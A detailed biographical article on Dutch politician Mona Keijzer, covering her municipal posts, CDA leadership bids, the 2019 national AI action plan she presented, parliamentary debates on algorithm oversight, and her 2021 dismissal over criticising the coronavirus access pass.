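# Mona Keijzer: her political career from local government to state secretary and minister

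## Education, local government and the House of Representatives, 1987 to 2017

Mona Keijzer (born 9 October 1968 in Edam) is a Dutch politician who has held office in local government, parliament and two cabinets. She sat in the House of Representatives, the directly elected, 150-seat lower chamber, for the Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA) from 2012 to 2017. She then became State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate Policy and, in that post, presented the country's first national plan for artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Mark Rutte dismissed her in September 2021 after she publicly criticised the cabinet's coronavirus policy. She joined the Farmer–Citizen Movement (BoerBurgerBeweging, BBB) in 2023 and was minister of housing and spatial planning and a deputy prime minister from July 2024 to February 2026. She has since left BBB and sits in the House as an independent. On 3 December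 2026 she announced a new social-conservative party. According to Nieuws.nl's *Mona Keijzer begint nieuwe sociaal-conservatieve partij* (2026), almost 4,000 people had joined by then, and she planned to reveal its name on 7 December.

### Cabinets, lists and the CDA

A Dutch minister normally heads a ministry and votes in the council of ministers, where the cabinet takes its decisions. A state secretary runs part of a ministry under a minister and answers directly to parliament for that part. State secretaries are not full members of the council and attend only when their own subjects come up. The rule of cabinet unity requires both ministers and state secretaries to defend the cabinet's joint decisions in public or leave office.

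No party comes near the 76 seats needed for a majority, so several parties have to negotiate a coalition after each election. In 2012 the liberal VVD (41 seats) and the Labour Party, PvdA (38), took 54 days to form one, which is fast by Dutch standards. When a coalition collapses, the prime minister offers the cabinet's resignation to the monarch, and the same people stay on as a caretaker cabinet that handles current business until a successor takes over. Rutte's first cabinet, a coalition of VVD and CDA, resigned on 23 April 2012 and was still in office at the start of November.

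Voters choose one candidate from one party's list. The list's total votes determine how many seats the party gets, and the seats go to candidates in the order the party has set, starting with the list leader (*lijsttrekker*), who is normally also the political leader. Votes for an individual candidate are called preference votes. A candidate low on the list can win a seat ahead of those placed higher by getting enough preference votes (a quarter of the votes needed for one seat), but few do. For candidates near the top, preference votes mostly measure personal support.

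The party list also determines who fills vacant seats. Members of parliament who join a new cabinet give up their seats, although a caretaker minister or state secretary who wins a seat at an election may hold both for a while, as Keijzer did in 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Coronavirus critic Mona Keijzer turns down chance to return as MP* (2022) reports that when the CDA leader Wopke Hoekstra became foreign minister, Keijzer was entitled to his seat because of her list position, but she declined it, months after her dismissal.

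From 1989 to 2023 Keijzer belonged to the CDA, a centre-right party that grew out of one Catholic and two Protestant parties. *Party profile* (2012), a post on the blog QuirksMode, classes the CDA as a catch-all party and says that it and its predecessors governed from 1918 to 1994. Their votes came from churchgoers. In the mid-1950s, according to *Inleiding CDA*, a University of Groningen study, 87 per cent of Catholic voters chose the Catholic party and 82 per cent of orthodox Reformed voters chose theirs. By 1999 only 46 per cent of Reformed people who planned to vote intended to choose the CDA.

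Without that automatic support, the party's results swung widely. *Op de golven van de kiezersgunst* traces them from 54 seats in the late 1980s, through opposition in the 1990s, back to more than forty seats under Prime Minister Jan Peter Balkenende. In 2010 the CDA fell to 21. The party's post-mortem, *Verder na de klap*, lists the losses town by town. In Purmerend, north of Amsterdam, where Keijzer was then on the town's executive, the party's share dropped from 18 per cent to 6.

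### Waterland and Purmerend

Keijzer studied at the University of Amsterdam, first legal public administration from 1987 to 1992 and then, while working, Dutch law until 1997, specialising in planning law, environmental law and environmental policy. She dealt with planning law again as minister from 2024. The CV that accompanied her appointment as minister, held by the Eerste Kamer (the Dutch senate) as *Mona Keijzer, Minister van Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening, 4e viceminister-president*, begins her career in 1991 with two years as a legal policy officer for Waterland, a rural municipality just north of Amsterdam. She then did a management traineeship at Leiden University's arts faculty. From 1995 to 1998 she held legal posts at the environmental inspectorate in the province of Gelderland and at the municipality of Almere.

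By then she was already in politics, having joined Waterland's municipal council for the CDA in 1994. She led the party's group there for the last two years of her term. In April 1998 she became deputy mayor and an alderwoman (*wethouder*), a member of the municipal executive. Her portfolio covered welfare, education, social affairs, spatial planning, the environment and housing. She also sat on the general board of the regional water authority for most of the years from 1999 to 2007. In 2003 she joined the supervisory board of a foundation that ran 16 Protestant and Catholic primary schools, and she later chaired the board.

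In January 2005 she left the executive for the law firm Abma Schreurs in Purmerend, where she practised as a lawyer and mediator. Her CV from her time as a BBB member of parliament, Eerste Kamer's *Curriculum Vitae Mona Keijzer*, lists cases involving building and environmental disputes with public authorities, quarrels between neighbours, youth care, and contact arrangements for children after a separation. She had both paying and legal aid clients. She practised only briefly, but when she stood for the CDA leadership a second time, in 2020, she told *De Telegraaf* that the party needed someone with her experience as a lawyer, alderwoman and MP (DutchNews.nl, 2020).

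She returned to local government in November 2007 as alderwoman in Purmerend, a much larger town than Waterland, and stayed until July 2012. Her portfolio was narrower, covering municipal care and culture, and she continued to work on both subjects in parliament. Sources differ on some of these dates. Her CV lists the law firm under 2006–2007 rather than 2005–2006, and the biography on parliament's website splits her Waterland term in two around 2003. According to other accounts, she left Waterland in 2006.

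Keijzer's whole municipal career took place in Waterland and Purmerend. None of her CVs lists a local office in neighbouring Edam-Volendam, though people often associate her with it. She comes from there, and the House of Representatives' *Mona Keijzer* also gives it as her place of residence.

### The leadership contest of 2012

Balkenende resigned as CDA leader after the defeat of 2010, and for almost two years nobody formally replaced him. QuirksMode's *Even more CDA problems* (2012) describes a party run by a triumvirate of deputy prime minister Maxime Verhagen, parliamentary leader Sybrand van Haersma Buma and party chair Ruth Peetoom. The CDA was quarrelling over its direction. It governed with the VVD in a minority cabinet that depended on the Party for Freedom (PVV), the anti-immigration party of Geert Wilders, and the blog post suggests that a moderate group of party leaders blamed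 the CDA's losses on looking too much like Wilders. On 21 April 2012, the PVV withdrew its support over new austerity measures. The cabinet fell, and the CDA needed a list leader for the September election.

For the first time, the party board let the members choose the lead candidate. *De opkomst van lijsttrekkersverkiezingen* (2012), by the constitutional lawyer Loeffen, sets out the rules. Any member could apply, and a committee checked the applicants for suitability. The CDA gave each member a single vote and planned a run-off between the top two if nobody passed 50 per cent. Most other Dutch parties with such elections let members rank the candidates, so one round always produces a winner. The vote was formally only a consultation, because under the party's rules the board nominates and the congress decides.

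Six people stood for the CDA leadership, with Buma the favourite. Liesbeth Spies was minister of the interior, Henk Bleker was state secretary for agriculture and Madeleine van Toorenburg was an MP. Keijzer and Marcel Wintels held no national office. On 18 May Buma won with 51.4 per cent, and Keijzer came second with 26.4 per cent. If Buma's share had been a point and a half lower, she would have faced him in a run-off. Wintels took 9.5 per cent, Bleker 7.3, Spies 3.7 and Van Toorenburg 1.7. DutchNews.nl's *Van Haersma Buma wins CDA leadership contest in single ballot* (2012) called Keijzer "a strong second" and introduced her as a town councillor from Purmerend, which slightly understated her position but gives an idea of how well known she was.

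Keijzer was less of an outsider in the party than she appeared. In 2010 she had chaired the CDA's national committee for the municipal elections, and in 2011 she joined its Strategic Council, a committee under the former minister Aart Jan de Geus that the board had asked to develop a programme for the next ten to fifteen years. Members who followed party business could have come across her name. The vote also suggests that members wanted someone new. The two candidates without national office took almost 36 per cent between them, while the two serving in the unpopular cabinet took 11.

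Four weeks after the vote, Keijzer visited a secondary school in Hoorn and told pupils that her success in the debates between the candidates had earned her such a high place on the list, according to a local party member's account in CDA Hoorn's *Nieuwsbrief nr.8* (2012). Asked why she had chosen the CDA, she answered that a society is strong when people shoulder things together, that every person has worth and flourishes only in relation to others, and that stewardship of the earth matters to her. In her view, government should step in only when people cannot solve a problem alone or with each other. She explained that socialists trust the state to put things right, while neoliberals trust the market.

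That was an explanation for teenagers rather than a campaign platform. It is orthodox Christian Democratic doctrine, and Buma could have given the same answer. If her campaign was similar, members who preferred her were choosing her personality and manner more than a different programme, which fits her own account of the debates. In that case, the contest is also weak evidence of her position in the party's argument about Wilders.

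The CDA was pleased with the contest. Loeffen records that it was good-natured, brought the party weeks of attention and gave Buma a large mandate to start with. GroenLinks, the green party, held a similar vote in the same year and damaged itself badly when its selection committee tried to keep a sitting MP off the ballot. Keijzer was rewarded with second place on the CDA's list for the September election, behind Buma.

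In 2010, Keijzer stood for the House at number 67 on the CDA's list and received 442 votes. In 2012, at number 2, she received 127,446, about twice the 63,000 or so needed for a seat. Not all of these votes reflected a personal following, because many Dutch voters who want to support a woman choose the first one on their party's list, and on the CDA's list that was Keijzer. The party still fell from 21 seats to 13.

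### In the House, 2012 to 2017

The VVD and PvdA governed without the CDA, so Keijzer spent her first five years in parliament in opposition. She was deputy chair of the CDA group and one of its busiest spokespersons. ACM's *Ms. Mona Keijzer*, a short biography that the Dutch competition authority published later, describes her as starting with long-term care for elderly and disabled people, then moving on to hospital care and to asylum, migration and integration. Her CVs also list youth care, medical ethics, and art and culture. Medical ethics, which covers subjects such as euthanasia, abortion and embryo research, is a sensitive brief for a party with Christian roots to give a newcomer.

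Keijzer worked on care in the House, as she had in Purmerend, where she ran municipal care until 2012. At the start of 2015 the cabinet made municipalities responsible for youth care and for much of the support people need to keep living at home, and it cut the budgets at the same time. They had to take over clients, contracts and assessments all at once. Keijzer knew from Purmerend what a municipal care department could handle, and she set up a hotline for people who had run into problems during the changeover.

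An opposition MP can use a hotline to press a municipality or ministry to resolve individual cases, and to gather cases that support an argument in a debate. Keijzer's Eerste Kamer CV stresses the first use, describing the hotline as help for people and calling it successful. It does not mention how many people called, how many of them got their care, or whether any rule changed as a result. Because "successful" is her own word in a document meant to recommend her, it is weak evidence of what the hotline achieved.

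The hotline is also the only concrete result this CV lists for her five years as a CDA member of parliament; the rest of the entry is a list of subjects. The entry for her four years as state secretary is much longer and includes three acts of parliament. This is partly because a cabinet member has civil servants to draft bills and usually a majority to pass them, while an opposition spokesperson has neither. Both CVs also list courses in presentation, media and speaking to large groups from 2012 to 2017.

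In March 2017 Keijzer again stood second on the list, and her preference votes rose to 165,384, 30 per cent more than in 2012. The party's seats rose faster, by almost half, from 13 to 19, so her gain looks more like part of the CDA's recovery than a cause of it. The CDA's evaluation committee mainly credited Peetoom and Buma for that recovery, and regarded the election as a milestone in the party's return to being a broad people's party.

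The result made the CDA a necessary coalition partner again. Talks lasted seven months and produced a four-party coalition, the third Rutte cabinet. Keijzer gave up her seat on 26 October 2017 to join it. She had spent most of the previous decade working on care, but her new post at Economic Affairs made her responsible for small businesses, telecommunications and the digital economy.

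## State Secretary for Economic Affairs, 2017 to 2021: artificial intelligence and the digital economy

As state secretary, Keijzer was responsible for innovation, competition, small business, telecommunications and the digital economy. She served under minister Eric Wiebes of the VVD for most of her term and was dismissed in September 2021.

Three members of the cabinet shared digital policy. According to an interview with Keijzer in the IT trade magazine Computable in early 2020, Ferdinand Grapperhaus at Justice handled digital security, Raymond Knops at the Interior digital government, and Keijzer the digital economy. Much of what MPs later asked her about AI concerned the government's own algorithms, which were mainly her colleagues' responsibility. She knew something about government IT from her years in opposition, when she had dealt with two troubled projects, the system for personal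 care budgets and the population register.

Most Dutch public money for innovation goes through general schemes that companies in any field can use, such as a tax credit for research and development. The cabinet also agrees research programmes with companies and universities under its "top sectors" policy. The 2017 coalition redirected that policy towards social problems such as climate and health, and included key technologies, the Dutch label for broadly applicable technologies such as AI, quantum technology and photonics. AI was therefore one item in an existing system when Keijzer became responsible for it, and it had little dedicated funding.

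### The AI action plan

In March 2019, at the Nederland Digitaal conference in Hilversum, Keijzer announced that the cabinet would present a strategic action plan for AI before the summer. Computable reported that the plan would cover education, research, data, the transparency of algorithms and ethics. At the same conference she accepted a code of conduct for AI from the trade association Nederland ICT.

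The employers' federations VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland had already initiated a national AI coalition, and a 2018 report by VNO-NCW and others became one of the main building blocks of the cabinet's plan. VNO-NCW's *Algoritmen die werken voor iedereen* lists Keijzer's ministry among the coalition's founders, with the research institute TNO and the universities' association. The coalition was also asking the ministry for money. Keijzer saw no problem in such closeness. In 2020 she told MPs that she cherished the business lobby behind the research agendas, because those companies contributed hundreds of millions themselves.

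NL AI Coalitie (2019) argued for moving quickly because the first to use AI gain most and leave others with a gap they often cannot close. The cabinet adopted much the same reasoning. The ministry's *Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019) warns of "winner-takes-all" markets in which the Netherlands could become dependent on others.

The plan appeared on 8 October 2019, a few months late, on the day the Dutch AI Coalition started with 65 members. Keijzer signed the covering letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2019), on behalf of herself and seven colleagues. The letter repeats the plan's summary almost word for word, so it is a cabinet text and is little evidence of her own views.

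The first of the plan's three tracks is about using AI for economic and social ends. Ministries would agree on research agendas for 2020–2023 with companies and universities, and they opened an online AI course to every civil servant. They also selected 21 proposals from companies for feasibility studies of AI in public services.

Track two covers the conditions for AI, such as skills, research, data and computing power. Its largest sum is over 200 million euros a year for personal training budgets. These were open to everyone below pension age and replaced an existing tax deduction, so they had little to do with AI. The track also includes about 3 million euros for research into how digital technology affects work, and talks with individual sectors about obstacles to sharing data. The day after the launch, the newspaper NRC reported that several universities were capping admissions to their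 AI degrees. The education minister had to explain this to parliament, partly on Keijzer's behalf, in *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2019).

Under the third track, "foundations", the cabinet commissioned a study of AI and public values from the WRR, its scientific advisory council. The cabinet also promised to find out whether regulators were equipped to supervise algorithms and whether there were gaps in supervision between them. It called for a European regulator with the power to impose obligations on dominant online platforms in advance.

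### What Keijzer and the cabinet said about risk

Keijzer's best-known sentence about AI has been mistranslated into English. NL Times' *Thousands turn out for World Summit AI* quotes the action plan as warning that "we are not outlived by this technology". The Dutch is *niet geleefd worden*. People use *geleefd worden*, literally "to be lived", when a diary or a job runs their life; "to outlive" is *overleven*. Keijzer meant that people should make AI work for them and not let it run their lives. She was not warning about human extinction, as the English version might suggest. Although NL Times attributes the sentence to the action plan, Computable and Security Management's *Extra geld voor ontwikkeling kunstmatige intelligentie* both attribute it to Keijzer herself.

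At the World Summit AI in Zaandam the next day, she said that AI would change how people live as well as how they earn money. She said most about the risks in the early 2020 interview with Computable, where she treated ethics as an economic subject, arguing that consumers won't use a technology they distrust and that the country then misses the gains. She said companies had to be able to explain how an algorithm reached a decision, and that the government would force them by law if they failed to. Her test for an acceptable system was whether you would want a relative to receive an unsigned, unexplained decision from a computer. She rejected both Chinese state surveillance and the way the large American technology companies treat privacy, and wanted common European rules.

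The cabinet listed the risks most fully in a letter that the interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, sent on the same day as the plan, also on Keijzer's behalf. Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2019) describes dangers to six values: equal treatment, privacy, free expression, human dignity, personal autonomy and the right to a fair trial. For example, biased data can produce discrimination, and people find it harder to contest a decision when they cannot see how an algorithm made it. The action plan adds research into national security.

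The letter devotes a few lines to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can perform general tasks instead of a single one. It states that such systems exist only in theory and that experts disagree on whether and when they will arrive. The rest covers only "narrow" AI, such as image recognition and Netflix recommendations, and leaves out the possibility that people lose control of much more capable systems. This was defensible as a description of AI in 2019, but disagreement about when general AI will arrive is as much a reason to prepare for it as to set it aside. ChatGPT, which handles a wide range of tasks, came out three years later.

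### How much of the money was new

Reports of the launch gave sums that measure different things. The government was spending 64 million euros on AI in 2019 and wanted to double that. The coalition's target was 2 billion euros in public and private money over seven years. Computable called the doubling an ambition, Security Management placed it in "the coming years", and NL Times expected it the next year. The "€192 million AI plan" in the NL Times headline appears to be 64 million for 2019 plus 128 million for 2020. If so, only 64 million of it would have been new.

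The plan's financial annex estimates the state's basic funding for AI research and innovation at about 45 million euros a year, including 15 million for companies taking part in European technology programmes and 10 million for defence research. The annex also mentions a recent grant of 19 million to six universities for research on how AI can strengthen human intelligence. The basic funding and the grant add up to 64 million, which is probably where the higher figure comes from.

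Even the 45 million is an estimate, since the general schemes do not set money aside for AI. According to the action plan, the ministry can see only afterwards how much went to AI. For the research tax credit, it counted projects whose descriptions contained a term such as "machine learning", and found 2,789 in 2014 and 7,491 in 2018. Nobody had checked whether those companies were developing AI. With this method, reported public spending on AI rises when companies do more AI work or merely use such terms more often, even if the cabinet makes no new decisions.

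On the eve of the launch, *Bedrijfsleven wil miljard in AI steken* (Hueck and Van Wijnen, 2019) reported that companies would invest over a billion euros in AI over seven years and wanted a substantial contribution from the government. Matching a billion would have required about 143 million euros a year in public money. If the cabinet had immediately doubled its annual 64 million and kept spending at that level for seven years, it would still have been about 100 million short.

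Keijzer conceded to Computable that the government had reserved some of the 2 billion earlier, but said that money was originally for other purposes, such as care projects that people were now also looking at from an AI perspective. That perspective may have improved the projects, but it didn't add to the total. She also argued, without giving figures, that Dutch investment was more effective than France's because the Dutch let experts in universities and companies decide where to invest, while France simply put a billion into a fund.

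The clearest new funding came in 2020, when the cabinet gave the AI Coalition 23.5 million euros for 2020–2024 (less than 5 million a year) on top of the basic funding, according to Computable.

### The committee debate of 12 March 2020

Five months after the launch, seven members of the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) questioned Keijzer about AI and key technologies for almost three hours. The verbatim record, Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020), shows that the pressure for more money came mainly from her own coalition. Kees Verhoeven of the liberal party D66 said the plan fell short. He objected that too much of the public billion came from general funds that the government attributed to AI afterwards, and that some came from uncertain sources, such as a national growth fund that was still only planned. Dennis Wiersma of the VVD said the plan contained 45 million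 a year, while a billion over seven years required about 145 million a year. Mustafa Amhaouch, from Keijzer's own CDA, thought money should not be the obstacle if there were good plans.

Keijzer gave a larger total in reply. She said the agreement with companies and universities contained 981 million euros for all key technologies, though part of that was an assumption. Adding an assumed 15 per cent of the research tax credit brought the total to over 1.1 billion a year. Wiersma asked how much of this was public. She replied that 567 million of the 981 million was private and that the public remainder was 424 million, though the correct remainder is 414 million. Asked for a percentage, she compared her figure with the agreement's total of 4.9 billion and got roughly 10 per cent, then withdrew the comparison because the 4.9 billion also included private money. The public money would have been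 about 15 per cent of the 2.85 billion that Wiersma gave for all public spending on innovation.

None of these figures was about AI alone. On AI, she said that her explanation of key technologies applied there too, and pointed to the growth fund and to five large companies, including Philips and KLM, that were paying for extra professors. She did not explain the gap between 45 and 145 million. She gave a more substantial reply to Wiersma's proposals for shifting money, saying that every choice for key technologies takes funds from something else and that the agreement he wanted to reopen had only just been signed.

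The opposition was more interested in oversight. Selçuk Öztürk of DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination, referred to SyRI, a fraud detection system that combined government data on citizens. A court had struck it down the month before. Öztürk wanted a separate supervisor for algorithms, a promise that the government would use no technology it could not explain and check, and a test of all existing algorithms against the criteria in the SyRI ruling. William Moorlag (PvdA) suggested certifying some algorithms in advance, as manufacturers do with a telephone plug. Within the coalition, the CDA and D66 had already argued for an "algorithm watchdog".

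Keijzer rejected a single watchdog for AI. She said AI had become a general-purpose technology, so such a body would have to understand every sector that uses it and would grow into a "moloch", an all-devouring giant. The Data Protection Authority already dealt with privacy and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights with discrimination, and she thought it wise to keep this division. The courts would eventually decide whether automated decisions met the ordinary legal duty to give reasons.

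Kathalijne Buitenweg of GroenLinks, who had worked at the Institute, doubted that it ever looked "under the bonnet" of an algorithm. Keijzer answered that discrimination law applies online as it does offline, and that the Institute would have to study the matter once somebody complained. Buitenweg replied that people often don't know that an algorithm has disadvantaged them, and asked who checks when nobody complains. Keijzer called it an incredibly interesting discussion but did not say who would check, and moved on to facial recognition. She said that privacy law forbids identifying strangers through smart glasses without their explicit consent, and that one could discuss whether shops should sell such glasses to private individuals at all.

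Keijzer said that predicting AI's medium-term effect on jobs and prosperity was *koffiedik kijken* (reading coffee grounds, or guesswork). With time running short, she skipped most of her folder on ethics, oversight, privacy and discrimination, saying that she had covered her general line in the earlier exchanges. She therefore did not answer Öztürk's request for a ban on unexplainable systems, his SyRI test, or the question of certification, even after Buitenweg raised certification again for high-risk AI. In a final exchange, she agreed with Öztürk that discrimination in society ends up in algorithms, and hoped that aware developers, diverse teams and organisations that support people who feel wronged would help.

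Some of this was not hers to answer, because Ollongren coordinated policy on AI and fundamental rights. But Keijzer could have mentioned two relevant promises in the plan she had sent to parliament. The cabinet was going to look for blind spots in supervision, and the minister for legal protection was exploring certification of AI in the justice system. By calling the existing division of supervision wise, she also prejudged an investigation that her own cabinet had announced. She warned companies that they must explain their algorithms or face a law, yet oddly said nothing when an MP asked for the same commitment from the government.

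MPs worried that AI researchers were leaving for Germany and elsewhere, and Keijzer promised to look for research on the subject before the summer. She kept that promise on 2 July 2020, when she wrote to the House about the mobility and retention of AI talent (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2020).

### What became of the plan

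In April 2021 the cabinet reserved 276 million euros for AiNed, the AI Coalition's investment programme, from the new National Growth Fund, the uncertain fund that Verhoeven had complained about. That equals about six years of the basic funding estimated in the 2019 plan. According to the Tweede Kamer record, a D66 member was still asking the economics minister in the 2024–25 session how the country would invest more in AI, and the minister named the Growth Fund and existing budgets.

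In 2021 the WRR published the study of public values commissioned under the plan. It compared AI to the steam engine and electricity and concluded that the government had to prepare for it more actively. The next cabinet welcomed the report in October 2022. In January 2023 the Data Protection Authority opened a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. This gave MPs a form of watchdog, but inside an existing regulator, as Keijzer had preferred.

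### Platforms, telecoms and small firms

In June 2019 Keijzer opened EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance. *Opening keynote* (Stadnik, 2019) summarises the approach she presented as self-regulation where possible and legislation when necessary. She mostly relied on self-regulation for AI, but she legislated, or asked the EU to legislate, on platforms, telecoms and small business.

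The Netherlands and France campaigned together for the European platform regulator demanded in the action plan. In October 2020 Keijzer and Cédric O, the French state secretary for digital affairs, called for a European authority that could act against "gatekeeper" platforms before they did damage, instead of after years of competition proceedings. Two months later the European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act. Its obligations have applied to the largest platforms since March 2024, and the Commission enforces them. The Commission was already working on the law when Keijzer and O made their call, so they probably strengthened the Commission's position more than they changed its plans.

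At home, three laws from her portfolio took effect within a year. Since October 2020 the government has been able to block a takeover of a telecoms company that threatens national security or public order. The Franchise Act of January 2021 protects shopkeepers and others who run a business under a chain's name. The chain must give them information at least four weeks before they sign. A voluntary code had already failed, so the case fits her rule about legislation. From July 2021 companies needed prior consent to make sales calls to consumers who were not already their customers. Previously, consumers had to put themselves on a register to avoid such calls.

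During the pandemic her ministry also ran support schemes for businesses that lost their income. In March 2020 it introduced a one-off payment of 4,000 euros, and from June it contributed to the fixed costs of small and medium-sized firms. Many of these firms were in hospitality, the sector at the centre of her public break with the cabinet in 2021.

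## Dismissal in 2021 and the move from CDA to BBB

Keijzer stood for the CDA leadership again in July 2020 and got a little over a tenth of the first-round votes, down from 26 per cent in 2012. Hugo de Jonge, the health minister, took just under half and Pieter Omtzigt, an MP, about 40 per cent. De Jonge narrowly won the run-off but gave up the position in December because of the pandemic, and finance minister Wopke Hoekstra replaced him.

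The CDA put Keijzer seventh on its list for the election of March 2021. She received 18,031 preference votes, about a ninth of her 2017 total. Her lower place explains part of the fall, since she had been directly below the leader in 2017. Her total was still slightly above the roughly 17,400 votes that could win a candidate a seat regardless of list order, but she did not need them because the CDA won 15 seats and she was seventh on the list.

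The constitution bars members of the government from sitting in parliament, but makes an exception for those who have offered their resignation. Rutte's cabinet had offered its resignation in January 2021 over a scandal in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Coalition talks were slow, so from 31 March Keijzer was both an MP and caretaker state secretary.

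### The access pass

On 13 August 2021 the cabinet decided to replace the 1.5-metre distancing rule with a coronavirus access pass. The first version applied to gatherings of more than 75 people. The final version, announced on 14 September, covered all indoor hospitality. According to Hart van Nederland's *Coronacommissie verhoort over vaccins en coronapas, Hugo de Jonge aan de beurt* (2026), vaccinated and recently recovered people automatically got a green tick, while others had to take a test that let them in for one day.

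Keijzer testified under oath about her part in coronavirus policy before a parliamentary inquiry in July 2026. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2026) records her account that Rutte, De Jonge, justice minister Ferdinand Grapperhaus and the national coordinator for security and counterterrorism prepared the measures, and that she could object in meetings but rarely changed anything by doing so. In December 2020 she refused to send retailers a letter about closing "non-essential" shops because it did not make clear whether chains such as HEMA could open. A furious Grapperhaus phoned her, and the cabinet later clarified the rule.

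Secrecy rules prevented her from repeating what colleagues had said in cabinet, but the inquiry had some of her messages. In October 2020 she wrote to Wiebes that hardly any of the cabinet members she spoke to individually supported the measures wholeheartedly. On 13 August 2021 she told an official that the day had been very hard for her and complained of collective tunnel vision. Because she wrote these messages at the time, they are better evidence than her memory that she objected well before the interview that led to her dismissal.

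She had not always opposed passes. Her ministry helped to organise trial events for people who had tested negative, and she agreed to reopen nightclubs in June 2021 for visitors with proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test. Infections rose so fast that the cabinet closed the clubs again on 9 July. A committee member asked why she had accepted the pass in June despite her objections. She answered that it had made something possible while the distancing rule still applied. In August the cabinet was dropping that rule, and she saw no reason to replace it with a new restriction.

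### From 13 August to 25 September

By her account, she told Hoekstra and the party chair, Marnix van Rij, on the evening of 13 August that she could not go on. A month of discussions within the CDA followed, for which she wrote a long paper, but they changed nothing. On 14 September she told Rutte the same. He suggested that she make a statement and leave the coronavirus part of her work to a colleague. His suggestion was awkward for the CDA because she would have publicly distanced herself from De Jonge, a CDA minister.

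On 16 September Keijzer told Hoekstra and Van Rij that she would resign. That evening foreign minister Sigrid Kaag stepped down after the House censured her over the evacuation of Kabul, and defence minister Ank Bijleveld followed the next day. Keijzer thought it improper to resign at the same time. The following week she did not want to overshadow the budget debates, and then Rutte was in New York for the United Nations. In the meantime she gave an interview to *De Telegraaf*.

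The newspaper published Keijzer's comments on Saturday 25 September, the day the coronavirus pass came into force. DutchNews' *Junior minister Mona Keijzer sacked for coronavirus pass comments* (2021) reported that she expressed great doubts about the pass. She said that if people had to fear each other unless they could show proof, the country should ask itself, "do we want to go this way?" (NL Times, *State Secretary Keijzer fired for publicly criticizing coronavirus access pass*, 2021).

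She had warned Hoekstra, Grapperhaus and De Jonge on the Friday evening. Rutte phoned from New York on Saturday morning and asked her to resign. She refused, saying she had offered to go earlier, when nobody wanted her to. Rutte (2021), in *Kabinetsformatie 2017*, told the House the same day that he had recommended her immediate dismissal. He had the consent of her minister, Stef Blok, and had consulted the three deputy prime ministers. He said her statements conflicted with important decisions the cabinet had recently taken.

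Hoekstra was involved in the decision too, according to NL Times. He publicly said he deeply regretted it and thanked her for her work for small businesses. Hekkens (2021), in *Het kleine gelijk van Mona Keijzer*, reports that the CDA backed the dismissal and that De Jonge and Grapperhaus shared Rutte's anger. Keijzer also gave up her House seat on 27 September.

### Cabinet unity

Rutte defended himself at the Tweede Kamer's question time (*Vragenuur*) on 28 September. He accepted that cabinet members may sometimes let their doubts show, but objected that Keijzer had attacked existing policy, had said nobody could explain it logically, and had done so on the day it took effect. Jan Paternotte of D66 added that she had made life harder for the business owners and mayors who had to enforce the pass that weekend.

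Keijzer hardly disputed the rule itself. She told the inquiry that she had known the interview would almost certainly end her time in office, though she hoped against her better judgement that the policy would change. She also said that Blok had sent her a message questioning the need for the pass. If so, Blok, who consented to her dismissal, had some of the same doubts but kept them private.

Keijzer could have resigned before opposing the policy in a newspaper. When a committee member pointed out that nobody can force a state secretary to stay, she agreed, and she conceded that Rutte had never explicitly refused her resignation. Her reasons for waiting were considerate towards colleagues, but they concerned only when she should leave. Conscience explains why she wanted to resign, but not why she should have been able to oppose the policy publicly and stay in office.

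The procedure Rutte followed was harder to defend than his reasons for the dismissal. Omtzigt, who had left the CDA that summer, pointed out that under the cabinet's own rules the full council of ministers decides on a dismissal. Rutte replied that consulting the deputy prime ministers was enough, as it had been for appointments for 30 or 40 years. He admitted that the rules, read literally, required a council decision for appointments too. Omtzigt answered that a dismissal is different, and he had a point, because Keijzer lost the chance to defend herself before the council, whereas a new minister loses nothing if it does not meet. A council meeting would probably not have changed the result, since all four coalition parties had agreed.

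Kees van der Staaij of the SGP, a small orthodox Protestant party, accepted the argument about cabinet unity but objected to the haste of the dismissal. Caroline van der Plas, then BBB's only MP, thought a cabinet should be proud of a member who took people's worries so seriously. Two years later, Keijzer was a candidate on BBB's list.

### Fundamental rights

Keijzer argued that the government may restrict a fundamental right only if the measure serves a clear purpose, works, is proportionate, and has no milder alternative. She thought the coronavirus pass did not meet these conditions, since most adults had been able to get vaccinated and over 90 per cent of the oldest had done so. She objected that the pass restricted free movement, pressured people to accept a medical treatment, and made waiters enforce it for the state. She also suspected a hidden purpose, because De Jonge had said on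 13 August that admitting everyone on a test alone would remove the incentive to get vaccinated.

Keijzer and Rutte disagreed mainly about what dropping the distancing rule meant. Keijzer thought it showed that the danger had largely passed, so a new restriction made no sense. Rutte said the cabinet could drop distancing only because it had the pass. He told MPs that without the pass, the country risked between 2,000 and 3,500 extra intensive care admissions, possibly in a short period.

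Infections surged that winter, distancing returned in November and the country went into lockdown in December. Keijzer was wrong to think the pandemic was over, and the pass did not achieve what Rutte had hoped. But she was right about where the policy was heading. In a statement after her dismissal, she warned against "2G", a system that admits only vaccinated and recovered people. Rutte told MPs there were no plans for it, though he would not rule it out. The cabinet later proposed it, but the House blocked it.

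She had less to say about alternatives. At the inquiry she pointed to Sweden, which kept more of society open. Committee members asked whether that approach would have kept hospitals from running out of room in the Netherlands, which is much more densely populated. She replied that Sweden has crowded cities too, and advised them to ask an intensive care specialist. Rutte testified that a future cabinet would make the same choices unless parliament chose an aim other than preventing such a shortage, according to Hart van Nederland's *Rutte staat nog altijd achter keuzes coronacrisis* (2026). He did not consider isolating the vulnerable or accepting more deaths serious options. Keijzer called protecting hospitals a legitimate aim, but not one to pursue regardless of the consequences, and never specified which consequences she would accept.

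### Precedents

The closest precedent is Jan Glastra van Loon, state secretary for justice, who left in 1975 after publicly criticising senior civil servants at his ministry. He had clashed with his minister, Dries van Agt, rather than with a decision of the whole cabinet, and the government let him resign.

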